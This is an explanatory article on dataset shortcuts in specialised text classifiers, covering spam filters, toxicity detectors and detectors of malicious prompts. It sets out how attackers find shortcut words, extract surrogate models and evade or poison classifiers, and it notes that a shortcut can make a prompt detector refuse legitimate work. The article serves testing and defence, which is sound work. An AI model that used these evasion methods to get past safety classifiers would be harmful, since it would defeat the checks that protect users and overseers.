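# Dataset shortcuts as a security weakness in specialised text classifiers

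## What a dataset shortcut is and why it is a security weakness

A specialised text classifier is a model trained to give a text one of a few fixed labels for one purpose, such as filtering spam, marking online comments as toxic, or detecting prompts written to subvert an AI system. These classifiers learn from labelled examples, in which some words happen to appear mostly under one label although they have nothing to do with what the label means. A classifier that relies on such a coincidence has learned a dataset shortcut. This is a security weakness because anyone who finds the shortcut can change the label the classifier assigns by changing a few words, without changing what the text means.

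Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, illustrate the idea with film reviews. If the name "Spielberg" appears mostly in favourable reviews, a model may label a review positive because it contains the name, even when the reviewer was disappointed. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name, and changing nothing else, then changes the prediction to negative.

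### What a test score measures

To build a classifier, a developer collects texts, labels each one, and runs a training algorithm on them. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels. A survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), traces much of the problem to the fact that the training task specifies the answers but not how the model should reach them. If an accidental cue is easier to learn than the real one, or less noisy, the model tends to learn the accidental cue.

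The developer normally sets aside a random part of the collection before training and uses it as a test set for the finished model. A good score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training texts. But a random split puts the same accidental patterns in both parts, so a rule that exploits them works as well on the test set as it did in training.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position. A network that used shape would also have passed the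 first test, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so the test score could not show which rule the network had learned. They also cite a medical case, in which a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could make a fair guess from that because some hospitals saw more pneumonia than others.

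### Shortcut, spurious correlation, artefact

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source. Shortcuts work on both and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the rule the developer intended would still work. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on what the developer intended. A model that sorts birds by the landscape behind them is using a shortcut if its developer wanted it to identify species, but not if the developer wanted it to identify habitats.

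A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of beer reviews, where professionals write more formally than amateurs and rate more harshly, so formal language goes with low ratings. Other spurious correlations, called artefacts, link a surface feature to a label because of how the data was collected.

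Researchers disagree about how to tell a spurious correlation from a legitimate one. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review, because a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in sarcasm or after a "not". Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different words alike. In a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the dangerous correlations requires knowledge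 of the task.

Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for security, because an attacker wants words that change the classifier's output without changing the text's meaning. The stricter view still matters to defenders, because a model that gives "amazing" full weight in every context can also be attacked by someone who uses the word where it expresses no praise.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

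Much of the evidence about artefacts comes from natural language inference, a task with no security purpose. The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. It should be impossible to determine the label from the hypothesis alone.

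This work relies mainly on two datasets. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed some 2,500 crowd workers a photo's caption but not the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same procedure to build MultiNLI, or MNLI, which they described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 433,000 pairs draw on ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI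 has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, then trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text as a collection of words and two-word sequences, to label each pair from its hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. Next they split each test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not, and ran three strong inference models of the time on both. The table gives their figures in per cent. The last three columns show the results for DIIN, the best of the three models.

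| Test set | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only | DIIN, all pairs | DIIN, easy | DIIN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

The crowd workers left clues to each sentence's label in their wording. To write a false sentence quickly, many added "nobody" or "no", or described the people in the photo as sleeping. True sentences used generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appeared in the example in the instructions. Neutral sentences added details and reasons, which made them longer. Even the most telling words were fairly rare, so no single word gave away most of the labels.

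DIIN's score of 72.7% on the hard SNLI pairs is about twice what guessing would give, so the model relied on more than the clues. The drop of about twenty points is still large. In every hard pair, the clues led fastText to the wrong label, and an attacker would try to write text of the same kind.

Language models can leave worse artefacts in a dataset than crowd workers do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the machine-written data, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set that GPT-4 wrote. These models date from 2023 and nobody filtered their output, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

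Collecting more data in the same way does not help either, and Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose a word by itself predicts nothing, so that half the texts containing it are positive and half negative. Now suppose the people who build the dataset discard a share *r* of the negative ones, because the word feels wrong there. For every positive text they keep 1 − *r* negative ones, and the share of positive texts among those with the word becomes

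P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

When *r* is one half, this share is two thirds. A larger dataset only brings the observed share closer to two thirds and makes slight biases easier to confirm with a statistical test.

A model does not necessarily use an artefact in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that, in the MNLI dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. When they removed such cues from sentences and checked how the predictions changed, they found that BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, relied on cues for contradiction that the closely related RoBERTa did not use, though both had trained on the same data.

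### From unreliable to insecure

Honest users trigger a shortcut only by accident, but an attacker can trigger it on purpose. Suppose a filter passes any spam containing a certain rare word, and one spam message in a thousand contains it. The shortcut reduces the filter's catch by 0.1%, which no developer would notice. But if a spammer learns the word and puts it in every message, the same filter catches none of that spammer's mail. Average accuracy is a poor guide to performance under this attack because it depends on how often each kind of input appears, which the attacker controls.

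Experiments by Zhou and colleagues indicate how far accuracy can fall. They inserted the word "honestly" into restaurant and business reviews, with a probability that rose from zero for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. BERT, trained on these reviews, scored 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% when they reversed it. When the labels were four emotions, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. They planted these correlations at full strength, and a natural artefact would usually reduce accuracy less.

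Security engineers had noticed the general problem well before this. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) argues that spam filters and intrusion detectors face adversaries who adapt, and that the usual cycle of design and testing needs to include a security evaluation. In one of its examples, a spammer misspells typical spam words. This hides real evidence from the filter and needs no shortcut, so a successful evasion does not by itself show that the dataset is at fault.

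Recent work still finds that clean test scores are a poor guide to robustness. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), which includes an experiment on a small language model trained to detect SMS spam, concludes that developers must measure robustness directly rather than infer it from performance on unaltered messages. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) reports that extra training for security work improved a language model's classifications on familiar inputs but also introduced weaknesses that standard evaluation is not designed to detect.

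### Who can do what

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters an input so that it gets the wrong label. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data so that the classifier learns something the attacker wants. NIST dates evasion of spam filters to 2004 and poisoning of them to 2008.

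A backdoor combines the two. The attacker adds training examples in which a chosen trigger always appears with a chosen label, then inserts the trigger into any text they want the classifier to give that label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a backdoor as a shortcut based on a deliberately planted correlation. An artefact gives an attacker much the same opportunity without any tampering with the training data, because the people who built the dataset introduced the correlation by mistake.

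Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, they can inspect its internals and compute which changes to a text would most affect the verdict. They can also search for universal triggers, which are short sequences that push almost any input towards one label. NIST regards white-box access as the worst case and therefore worth testing. With black-box access, attackers can only submit texts and observe the outputs, which may be a confidence score or just the label. This is slower, though NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

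An attacker who cannot query the target can train a surrogate model to imitate it and attack the surrogate instead. The attack often works on the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Shortcuts can make even the surrogate unnecessary, because an attacker can search the training data for artefacts if the data are public or resemble public data. Keeping the classifier secret then protects it only to the extent that it does not rely on those artefacts, as RoBERTa did not rely on cues that BERT used.

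### Two directions of error

A classifier can pass harmful text or block harmless text, and what each mistake costs depends on the job.

| Classifier | If harmful text passes | If it blocks harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or phishing filter | Fraud reaches the inbox | An invoice or a job offer disappears |
| Toxicity detector | Abuse stays online | Ordinary comments vanish |
| Detector of malicious prompts | Hostile instructions reach an AI system | The system refuses legitimate work |
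| Classifier of computer commands | An intrusion goes unnoticed | Analysts chase false alarms |

A jailbreak is an input that gets a general language model to do something it was trained to refuse. Deceiving a detector of malicious prompts is a different task, though an attacker may need to do both.

One shortcut can cause both missed attacks and false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this in data for training language models to resist prompt attacks. The attack examples are full of stock phrases, and few harmless examples contain similar ones, so the model learns to treat the phrases as signs of an attack. It then misses attacks that are worded differently and refuses harmless text that contains similar phrases. Zhou and colleagues note that terms for gender or race often go with the label "toxic" in toxicity data. People can therefore have comments removed for mentioning their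 own gender or race, even when no attacker is involved.

Some attackers want that second error. A business might want a rival's newsletters sent to the junk folder, and a political group might want its critics' posts removed. They could poison the training data or get loaded words into text that the victim will quote. NIST classes deliberate interference that denies other people reliable use of a system as an attack on availability, separate from attacks that make the system give the answer the attacker wants. Testers who count only the harmful texts that get through will miss attacks that cause harmless text to be flagged.

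To test a classifier for shortcuts, the tester first gathers suitable text, ranks words and word combinations by how strongly they are associated with each label, and checks which of them the model uses. The tester then measures how often adding words to a text lets it evade the classifier, searches the model for triggers, and works out whether a failure comes from the dataset or from something else, partly by trying the classifier on data from sources absent from its training data. The last step is repair, which can change the data, the training, or the checks around the finished classifier.

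## Gathering the text that the test needs

A test for shortcuts needs two collections of text. The tester searches the first, the search collection, for words that appear more often with one label than with the other. The second is a test set of labelled texts that the classifier did not train on. The tester alters these texts to see whether those words change the classifier's verdict. An attacker needs only the search collection, because the attacker can test the words on the live system. A spammer, for example, can try them out on real mailboxes.

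### The training set and public datasets

The training set itself is the best search collection, because it contains the accidental patterns that the classifier could have learned from its labels, at the right frequencies. The developer should have it, but outsiders often cannot even find out what it contained. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and found that only 7.1% name their training datasets in the metadata. Some developers describe their data in the model's documentation instead, but when *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected the documentation of 500 models by hand, nearly 68% gave no information about training data.

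An outsider can still make a good guess at the training data, because only a few email datasets are public and developers keep reusing the same ones. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, for example, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained two phishing detectors on 82,255 emails pooled from six public collections.

Many public datasets are old. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) notes that most widely used email datasets date from before 2010. It also cites an experiment in which classical machine-learning models trained on the old collections lost up to 40 points of accuracy on emails written by language models. Old data is still the right place to search if the target classifier was trained on it, but it will mislead a tester whose target was trained on recent mail.

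The other drawback is that many collections hold only one class. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) describes the Enron corpus, an archive of mail from a bankrupt American energy company, as a common source of harmless email, while the Nazario corpus contains only phishing. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) observed that public spam was plentiful but public legitimate mail was scarce, largely because of privacy concerns. They also found many legitimate messages in SpamArchive, a public spam collection of the time, so a tester should read a sample before trusting the labels.

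### Stand-ins for each class

A tester who has no suitable dataset can gather text for each class separately. For a spam filter, spam is easy to collect, and other ordinary English, such as news articles, can stand in for legitimate mail. The clearest evidence on how well this works comes from *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). A good-word attack evades a filter by adding words that are common in the class the attacker wants the message assigned to, in this case legitimate email.

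The researchers trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first eight days of May. The filters used just under 290,000 features, drawn from the words in each message and some properties of its headers.

Both filters give each feature a weight, add up the weights for a message, and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. They differ in how they set the weights. A naive Bayes filter calculates each one separately, from how often the word occurs in each class:

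weight(word) = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ].

A word more common in legitimate mail therefore gets a negative weight. A maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter sets all the weights together so that the totals predict the labels as well as possible. With both filters' thresholds set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. That rate of false alarms is high, though Lowd and Meek attribute some of it to users who had mislabelled their mail.

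To compare the two filters, they rescaled each one's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 brings that message down to the threshold, so the same words release half of all blocked spam. A word with a weight of −0.01 provides 1% of that reduction. On this scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, so the maximum entropy filter, though more accurate, contained words that were more useful to spammers.

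In the passive version of the attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words have negative weights. Lowd and Meek tried three ways of guessing. The crudest was to pick random words from a dictionary. Another was to pick the most frequent words in a body of ordinary English. The third, the frequency ratio, was to divide each word's frequency in ordinary English by its frequency in spam and pick the words with the highest ratios. For the spam frequencies, they used all the spam that SpamArchive had collected in April 2004, and they left out words that never appeared in it.

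They took ordinary English from four sources: Reuters news articles from 1987, the written and spoken parts of the British National Corpus, and a list of words that were common in 1992 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The table gives their estimates of how many added words the median blocked message would need to get through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
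|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | None | Raises the spam score | Raises the spam score |
| Most frequent words | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Most frequent words | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Most frequent words | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Most frequent words | Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Highest frequency ratio | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Highest frequency ratio | Written English | 133 | 305 |
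| Highest frequency ratio | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Highest frequency ratio | Usenet | 257 | 149 |

Random words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had been padding their messages with them for some time and the filters had learned this. Frequent words worked, but it usually took more than a thousand of them. The frequency ratio did far better because it is nearly the inverse of the naive Bayes formula, with news or conversation in place of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek point out that someone with the filter's exact training data and settings could recover its exact weights this way. Even 17-year-old newswire was close enough to real mail to reduce the number of words needed to 112.

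An attacker using words from Reuters needed the fewest against naive Bayes and the most against maximum entropy, while the reverse was true for Usenet. Without feedback, the attacker could not have known which source to choose. The comparison is a little unfair, since Lowd and Meek took the top 1,000 words by ratio from the other three sources and only 250 from the much shorter Usenet list. They also extrapolated the numbers from the typical weight of the words on each list, and some are larger than the list. Still, the gap between 112 and 735 words is wide enough that a tester should search several stand-in sources and keep the best candidates from each. In a separate active experiment, Lowd and Meek let the attacker query the filter, which greatly reduced the number of words needed.

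Wittel and Wu had found something different a year earlier. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, then padded one short spam message with random words in a thousand different ways. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate. With 100 dictionary words it passed none, though it rated 978 as unsure, and with 400 dictionary words it passed 858. CRM114 caught every version. Random dictionary words, which backfired against the Hotmail filters, therefore worked on SpamBayes when enough were added. A single spam message is weak evidence, but Wittel and Wu plausibly suggest that such disagreements arise because the filters had different training data or scored messages differently.

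Stand-ins work unevenly against newer classifiers too. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) trained a model on one public dataset and used it to attack a BERT classifier trained on another dataset for the same task, with one attempt per text and no queries. The attack succeeded on 0.7% of texts from one spam dataset and 5.1% from another, but on 43.3% and 54.6% of texts from two datasets for detecting sensitive information. It rewrote about half of each text, so the rates do not measure shortcuts alone. The low rates on spam may also reflect only a weak attack, so a tester should not treat them as proof that the spam classifiers were sound.

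### Copying the target through its answers

If the target accepts queries, the tester can submit the search collection to it and record the labels it returns. This is the first step of model extraction. The next is to train a surrogate model on the texts and labels. The tester can then inspect the surrogate's internals, or run tests on it that would take too many queries on the target.

Because the labels come from the target, they include its mistakes. If the target passes every message that contains a certain name, every message with that name in the new collection will be labelled "legitimate", whatever it is about. Stand-in data cannot reveal this. However, the target's answers do not show where a pattern came from, so the tester still needs the training data, or something like it, to tell a dataset artefact from another kind of fault.

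Extraction has also worked on a commercial product. The security company Proofpoint sold an email filter that wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities, anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the classifier and use it to learn how to write emails that score well. The entry covers versions of the filter up to 8 September 2019.

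Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. A copy would therefore probably have been of limited use and soon out of date. But Proofpoint also told customers that they could stop adding the scores to messages without making the filter less effective, so exposing the scores had served little purpose for many of them.

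Lowd and Meek proved in *Adversarial Learning* that for filters that simply add up weights, an attacker can find a nearly minimal disguise with a manageable number of queries. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) extended extraction, which uses queries to build a copy of the target, to classifiers built on BERT. It required none of the original training data and worked even when the queries were mostly nonsense, although texts closer to the original data worked better. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) then used such a copy to craft inputs that also fooled the target.

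*Model Privacy* (2025) estimates how the choice of query texts affects the cost of copying a classifier. The target was a hate-speech detector that returned a probability for each text and had been trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. With 1,000 queries drawn from the same dataset, the attacker could build a copy that performed 90% as well as the original. A similar copy took about five times as many queries when they came from a different hate-speech dataset. At an assumed cent per query, the queries would cost $10 in the first case and about $50 in the second, while labelling the original training data at a cent per comment would cost over $1,000.

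A surrogate improves most over the first thousand queries. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) trained logistic regression surrogates to copy logistic regression targets, using random queries that returned only a label. In theory, the share of texts on which surrogate and target disagree falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many queries. On six of the seven datasets, the measured rates were scattered around this prediction, and halving the disagreement took between about 2.4 and 9 times as many queries. A surrogate of a different type from its target would probably be harder to train.

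A tester also has to decide when a copy is good enough. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks on machine learning, distinguishes a copy's accuracy (how often it gives the correct label) from its agreement with the target. Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Agreement matters more for finding shortcuts, because the tester wants the copy to make the same mistakes as the target. The review also recommends that researchers report the number of queries, since a good copy means little if it took millions of queries to make.

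A surrogate can agree closely with a classifier even when the tester's texts are unlike the classifier's training data. In *HateBench* (2025), surrogates trained on about 5,800 answers agreed with three hate-speech detectors on 93% to 96% of texts. All the texts came from language models.

A surrogate that misses a shortcut affecting one message in a thousand can still agree with the target on 99.9% of ordinary messages. It can also learn a shortcut that the target does not have. The tester should therefore compare the two on texts that contain the candidate words, and confirm every important finding on the target itself.

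### Matching the test set

The test set needs texts of both classes that resemble each other in topic, length and source. Otherwise a word that only identifies the source will look like a sign of the class. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier on 53,973 emails from three public datasets, one of which included Enron's mail. The words "enron", "vince" and "houston" were among the strongest signs of a legitimate email.

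These words are excellent candidates for testing that classifier, because it trained on the Enron mail and gave them large weights. But if a tester uses the same pooled emails to look for shortcuts in a filter trained on a hospital's mail, the same three words will rank near the top and be false candidates, since the filter would not have learned to rely on them from the hospital's mail.

A small calculation shows how strong the illusion can be. Say that "houston" appears in 10% of one company's emails and 0.1% of everyone else's, whether or not they are phishing. If all the legitimate emails come from that company, all the phishing comes from elsewhere, and the two classes are the same size, the share of legitimate emails among those with the word is

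0.10 / (0.10 + 0.001) ≈ 99%.

If instead each source contributes equally to both classes, the share is 50% and the word drops out of the ranking.

Length causes a similar problem. If the legitimate emails in a collection are much longer than the phishing emails, words typical of long emails will look like signs of legitimacy. A classifier may also have learned to use length itself, as one trained on SNLI could, because the neutral sentences there are longer. When a tester adds fifty words to a phishing email and the verdict changes, the cause could be the words or the extra length.

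A change of source can also distort the measured effect of an attack. Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained two phishing detectors, one based on logistic regression and the other on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), on emails from six collections. The detectors scored 98.6% and 99.0% on held-out emails from those collections, but both scored about 64% on 275 emails that came from another source and had been altered to evade detection. Labelling all 275 as phishing would have scored 59%.

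Ahmed and Pourmoafi attribute the drop to the alterations, but they report no scores for the same emails before alteration. The drop therefore combines the effect of the changed words with that of the new source. Most errors were false alarms, with the detectors flagging 78 and 85 of the 112 legitimate emails. Perhaps these emails looked unlike the legitimate mail in the training data. Running each detector on the original and altered versions of every email would have separated the two effects.

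The test set should also include harmless texts that contain suspicious words. A classifier that flags every email containing "click" will score well on a test set where only the phishing emails contain that word. Chakravorty and colleagues wrote a marketing email with a discount, a deadline and an invitation to click, and both of their models classified it as phishing with more than 90% confidence. This was a single invented email, but most people receive many real ones like it.

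Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, built a collection for such cases. They used ChatGPT to write pairs of emails for a fictitious company. Each pair had one legitimate and one phishing email with a similar tone and scenario, such as a payroll adjustment or a shared document. Team members reviewed all 169 candidates and discarded 23. The final set has 77 legitimate and 69 phishing emails across 17 workplace themes.

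Many of the legitimate emails look suspicious. About 52% contain a link, compared with 67% of the phishing emails, and 45% open with a generic greeting, compared with 61%. When Winokur and colleagues asked 30 people to sort the emails, each additional suspicious feature cut the odds that they would recognise a legitimate email by about a third.

The matching is incomplete, though. Urgent language appears in 62% of the phishing emails but only 10% (eight) of the legitimate ones. Some of that difference reflects real phishing, which often works by hurrying people, but eight emails are too few to test whether a classifier treats urgency alone as proof of phishing. A tester who suspects that would need to write more harmless emails with real deadlines.

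A matched set can also contain artefacts. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 95.9% accuracy on this set from the text and sender alone, while the 30 people reached 82.1%. The forest may have found real evidence that people overlook, or it may have used clues to the label that ChatGPT left in the set. Language models left strong clues of this kind in the inference data that Proebsting and Poliak studied. The tester should search the matched set for such clues before using it to judge another classifier.

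## Ranking words and combinations by their link to a label

Once testers have a search collection, they count how often each word appears under each label. Even a small collection contains thousands of words, and most appear slightly more often under one label by chance. To decide which words to examine more closely, researchers mainly use three scores, which often give different results.

### Three scores for a word

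Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label is among texts that contain a word with how common it is overall:

PMI(*w*, *l*) = log [ P(*l* | *w*) / P(*l*) ].

Here *w* is the word, *l* is the label, P(*l*) is the share of all texts that have the label, and P(*l* | *w*) is its share among texts that contain the word. PMI is zero when the label is equally common with and without the word, and positive when the label is more common with it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

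Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by P(*w*, *l*), the share of all texts that both contain the word and have the label:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = P(*w*, *l*) × log [ P(*l* | *w*) / P(*l*) ].

Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic instead, which measures how surprising the counts would be if the word had no link to the label:

z = (p − p0) / √( p0(1 − p0) / n ).

In this formula, n is the number of texts that contain the word, p is the share of those texts that have the label, and p0 is the share expected if the word and the label are not linked. The denominator is the standard deviation of p, which is the typical gap between p and p0 that chance alone produces. A z of 2 therefore means a gap twice that size.

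For two equally common labels, p0 is one half. Otherwise, it should be the label's share of the whole collection. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) used this share to check a dataset of common-sense statements, about a fifth of which were plausible. If a tester used one half on a collection with 90% legitimate mail, almost every word would look like a sign of legitimacy.

An invented example shows how the scores differ. A tester has 10,000 messages, half labelled "blocked" and half labelled "allowed". Together, the messages contain 10,000 different words. The table gives the scores of three of these words for their link to "allowed".

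| Word | Messages with the word | Allowed messages among them | PMI (nats) | LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 340 | 0.53 | 0.018 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.0003 | 2 |
| C | 6,000 | 3,200 | 0.06 | 0.021 | 5.2 |

For word A, p is 340/400 = 0.85. Its PMI is ln(0.85/0.5) = 0.53, its LMI is 0.034 × 0.53 = 0.018, and its z is 0.35/0.025 = 14. Word B ranks higher than A by PMI, but A ranks far higher by LMI and z.

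PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that appears in exactly four messages and has no link to the label still has a one in sixteen chance of appearing only in allowed ones. If there are 1,600 such words, about 100 of them will tie with B for the highest possible PMI by luck. Gardner and colleagues note that earlier researchers worked around this by setting arbitrary minimum counts.

LMI has the opposite fault of ranking common words too high. Word C ranks first by LMI because it is in most messages, although only 53% of the messages that contain it are allowed. The same thing happened in real data when Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, used LMI to rank two-word phrases in FEVER, a dataset of claims that Wikipedia text supports, refutes or does not settle. The top phrase for refuted claims was "did not", with 83% of its uses in refuted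 claims. But "to be", with 50% of its uses in refuted claims, ranked above "unable to", with 88%, because "to be" is more common.

LMI did worse on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs from image captions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that only one of the top fifteen phrases for contradiction was an explicit negation ("nobody is"), though negation is one of the best-known artefacts there. Replacing the frequency in the formula with its logarithm reduced the weight of common phrases and brought more negations to the top.

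The z-statistic accounts for both the strength of a link and the number of texts behind it, but its threshold should depend on how many words are tested. At the usual 5% threshold, one in twenty unrelated words would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of words tested. A 1% risk spread over 10,000 words leaves one in a million for each word, which corresponds to a z of about 4.75. Word A passes easily and B fails. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) applied a 5% test to 50,000 hateful and 50,000 harmless tweets and found about 4,500 words that were significantly more common in the hateful ones. Many were slurs and insults, so a significant link is not necessarily accidental.

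A word can also have a high z but be of little use to an attacker. For a fixed p, z grows with the square root of n, so C passes the threshold despite its weak link to the label. Rare words can miss the threshold despite a strong link, since even a word that appears only in allowed messages needs to be in at least 23 of them to reach 4.75. The formula is also inaccurate for small counts, which is one reason to leave out words that appear fewer than 20 times, as Fang and colleagues do, or to use an exact binomial test for them. A sensible procedure is to use z to remove flukes and then sort the remaining words by PMI, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

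### From counts to a changed verdict

Suppose the tester trains a naive Bayes filter on these messages, like the one that Lowd and Meek attacked. For equally common labels, word A's weight towards blocking is

ln [ P(A | blocked) / P(A | allowed) ] = ln(60/340) ≈ −1.73.

A message with a total score of 3.0 has estimated odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of blocking. An attacker now adds A and a second, independent word with the same counts. The new score is

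3.0 − 2 × 1.7346 ≈ −0.47,

and since the filter blocks only messages with positive scores, this one gets through. An attacker who used words like C, with a weight of −0.13, would need 23 of them.

Word B never appears in a blocked message, so its weight would be infinite. To avoid this, filters usually add a small number to every count. Adding one gives B a weight of about −ln 5 = −1.61, almost as large as A's, even though there is very little statistical evidence that B is a sign of legitimate mail. B's link may well vanish in new mail, which would make it a case of overfitting rather than a shortcut, but an attacker could still use it against this filter. A tester with the exact training set should therefore keep a separate list of rare words with high PMI, though in a stand-in collection such words are mostly noise.

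Naive Bayes also treats words as independent evidence even when they are not. If "kind" and "regards" nearly always appear together, the filter counts one pattern twice, and an attacker who adds both words gets twice the benefit. A model that fits all its weights jointly, such as logistic regression, can split the pattern's weight between the two words.

### Should any single word predict the label?

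The rankings show which features are linked to a label, but not which links are illegitimate. Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that all of them are. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature is informative about the label, so with two labels, P(label | word) is one half for every word. Their z-statistic measures how far a dataset departs from this ideal. They accept that "amazing" may really be more common in favourable reviews, but they see this as a fact about how often reviewers use the word. In their view, a system that relies on it has not shown that it understands the review.

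Their model of biased collection explains why the departures persist. In that model, the expected p is 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the share of texts with the "wrong" label for a word that the dataset's builders discard. Putting this into the formula for z gives, on average,

z = √n × *r* / (2 − *r*).

With a slight bias of *r* = 0.1, the expected p is 52.6% however much data the developer collects. But z is about 0.5 with 100 texts containing the word, passes 4.75 at a little over 8,100, and reaches about 5.3 with 10,000. More data therefore makes the artefact easier to detect but doesn't weaken it, and gives a classifier more evidence for learning it.

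SNLI shows the same effect. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 of its words with a corrected 1% threshold and found far more artefacts than one would expect from PMI. They found many fewer in a random sample of about a quarter of the data. The words most strongly linked to "neutral" were "for" and "to", which are common and only slightly skewed. Slight skews can still affect a model. When they gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, words with high z raised the probability of the linked label by an average of 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words with low z. But one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in whole sentences could differ.

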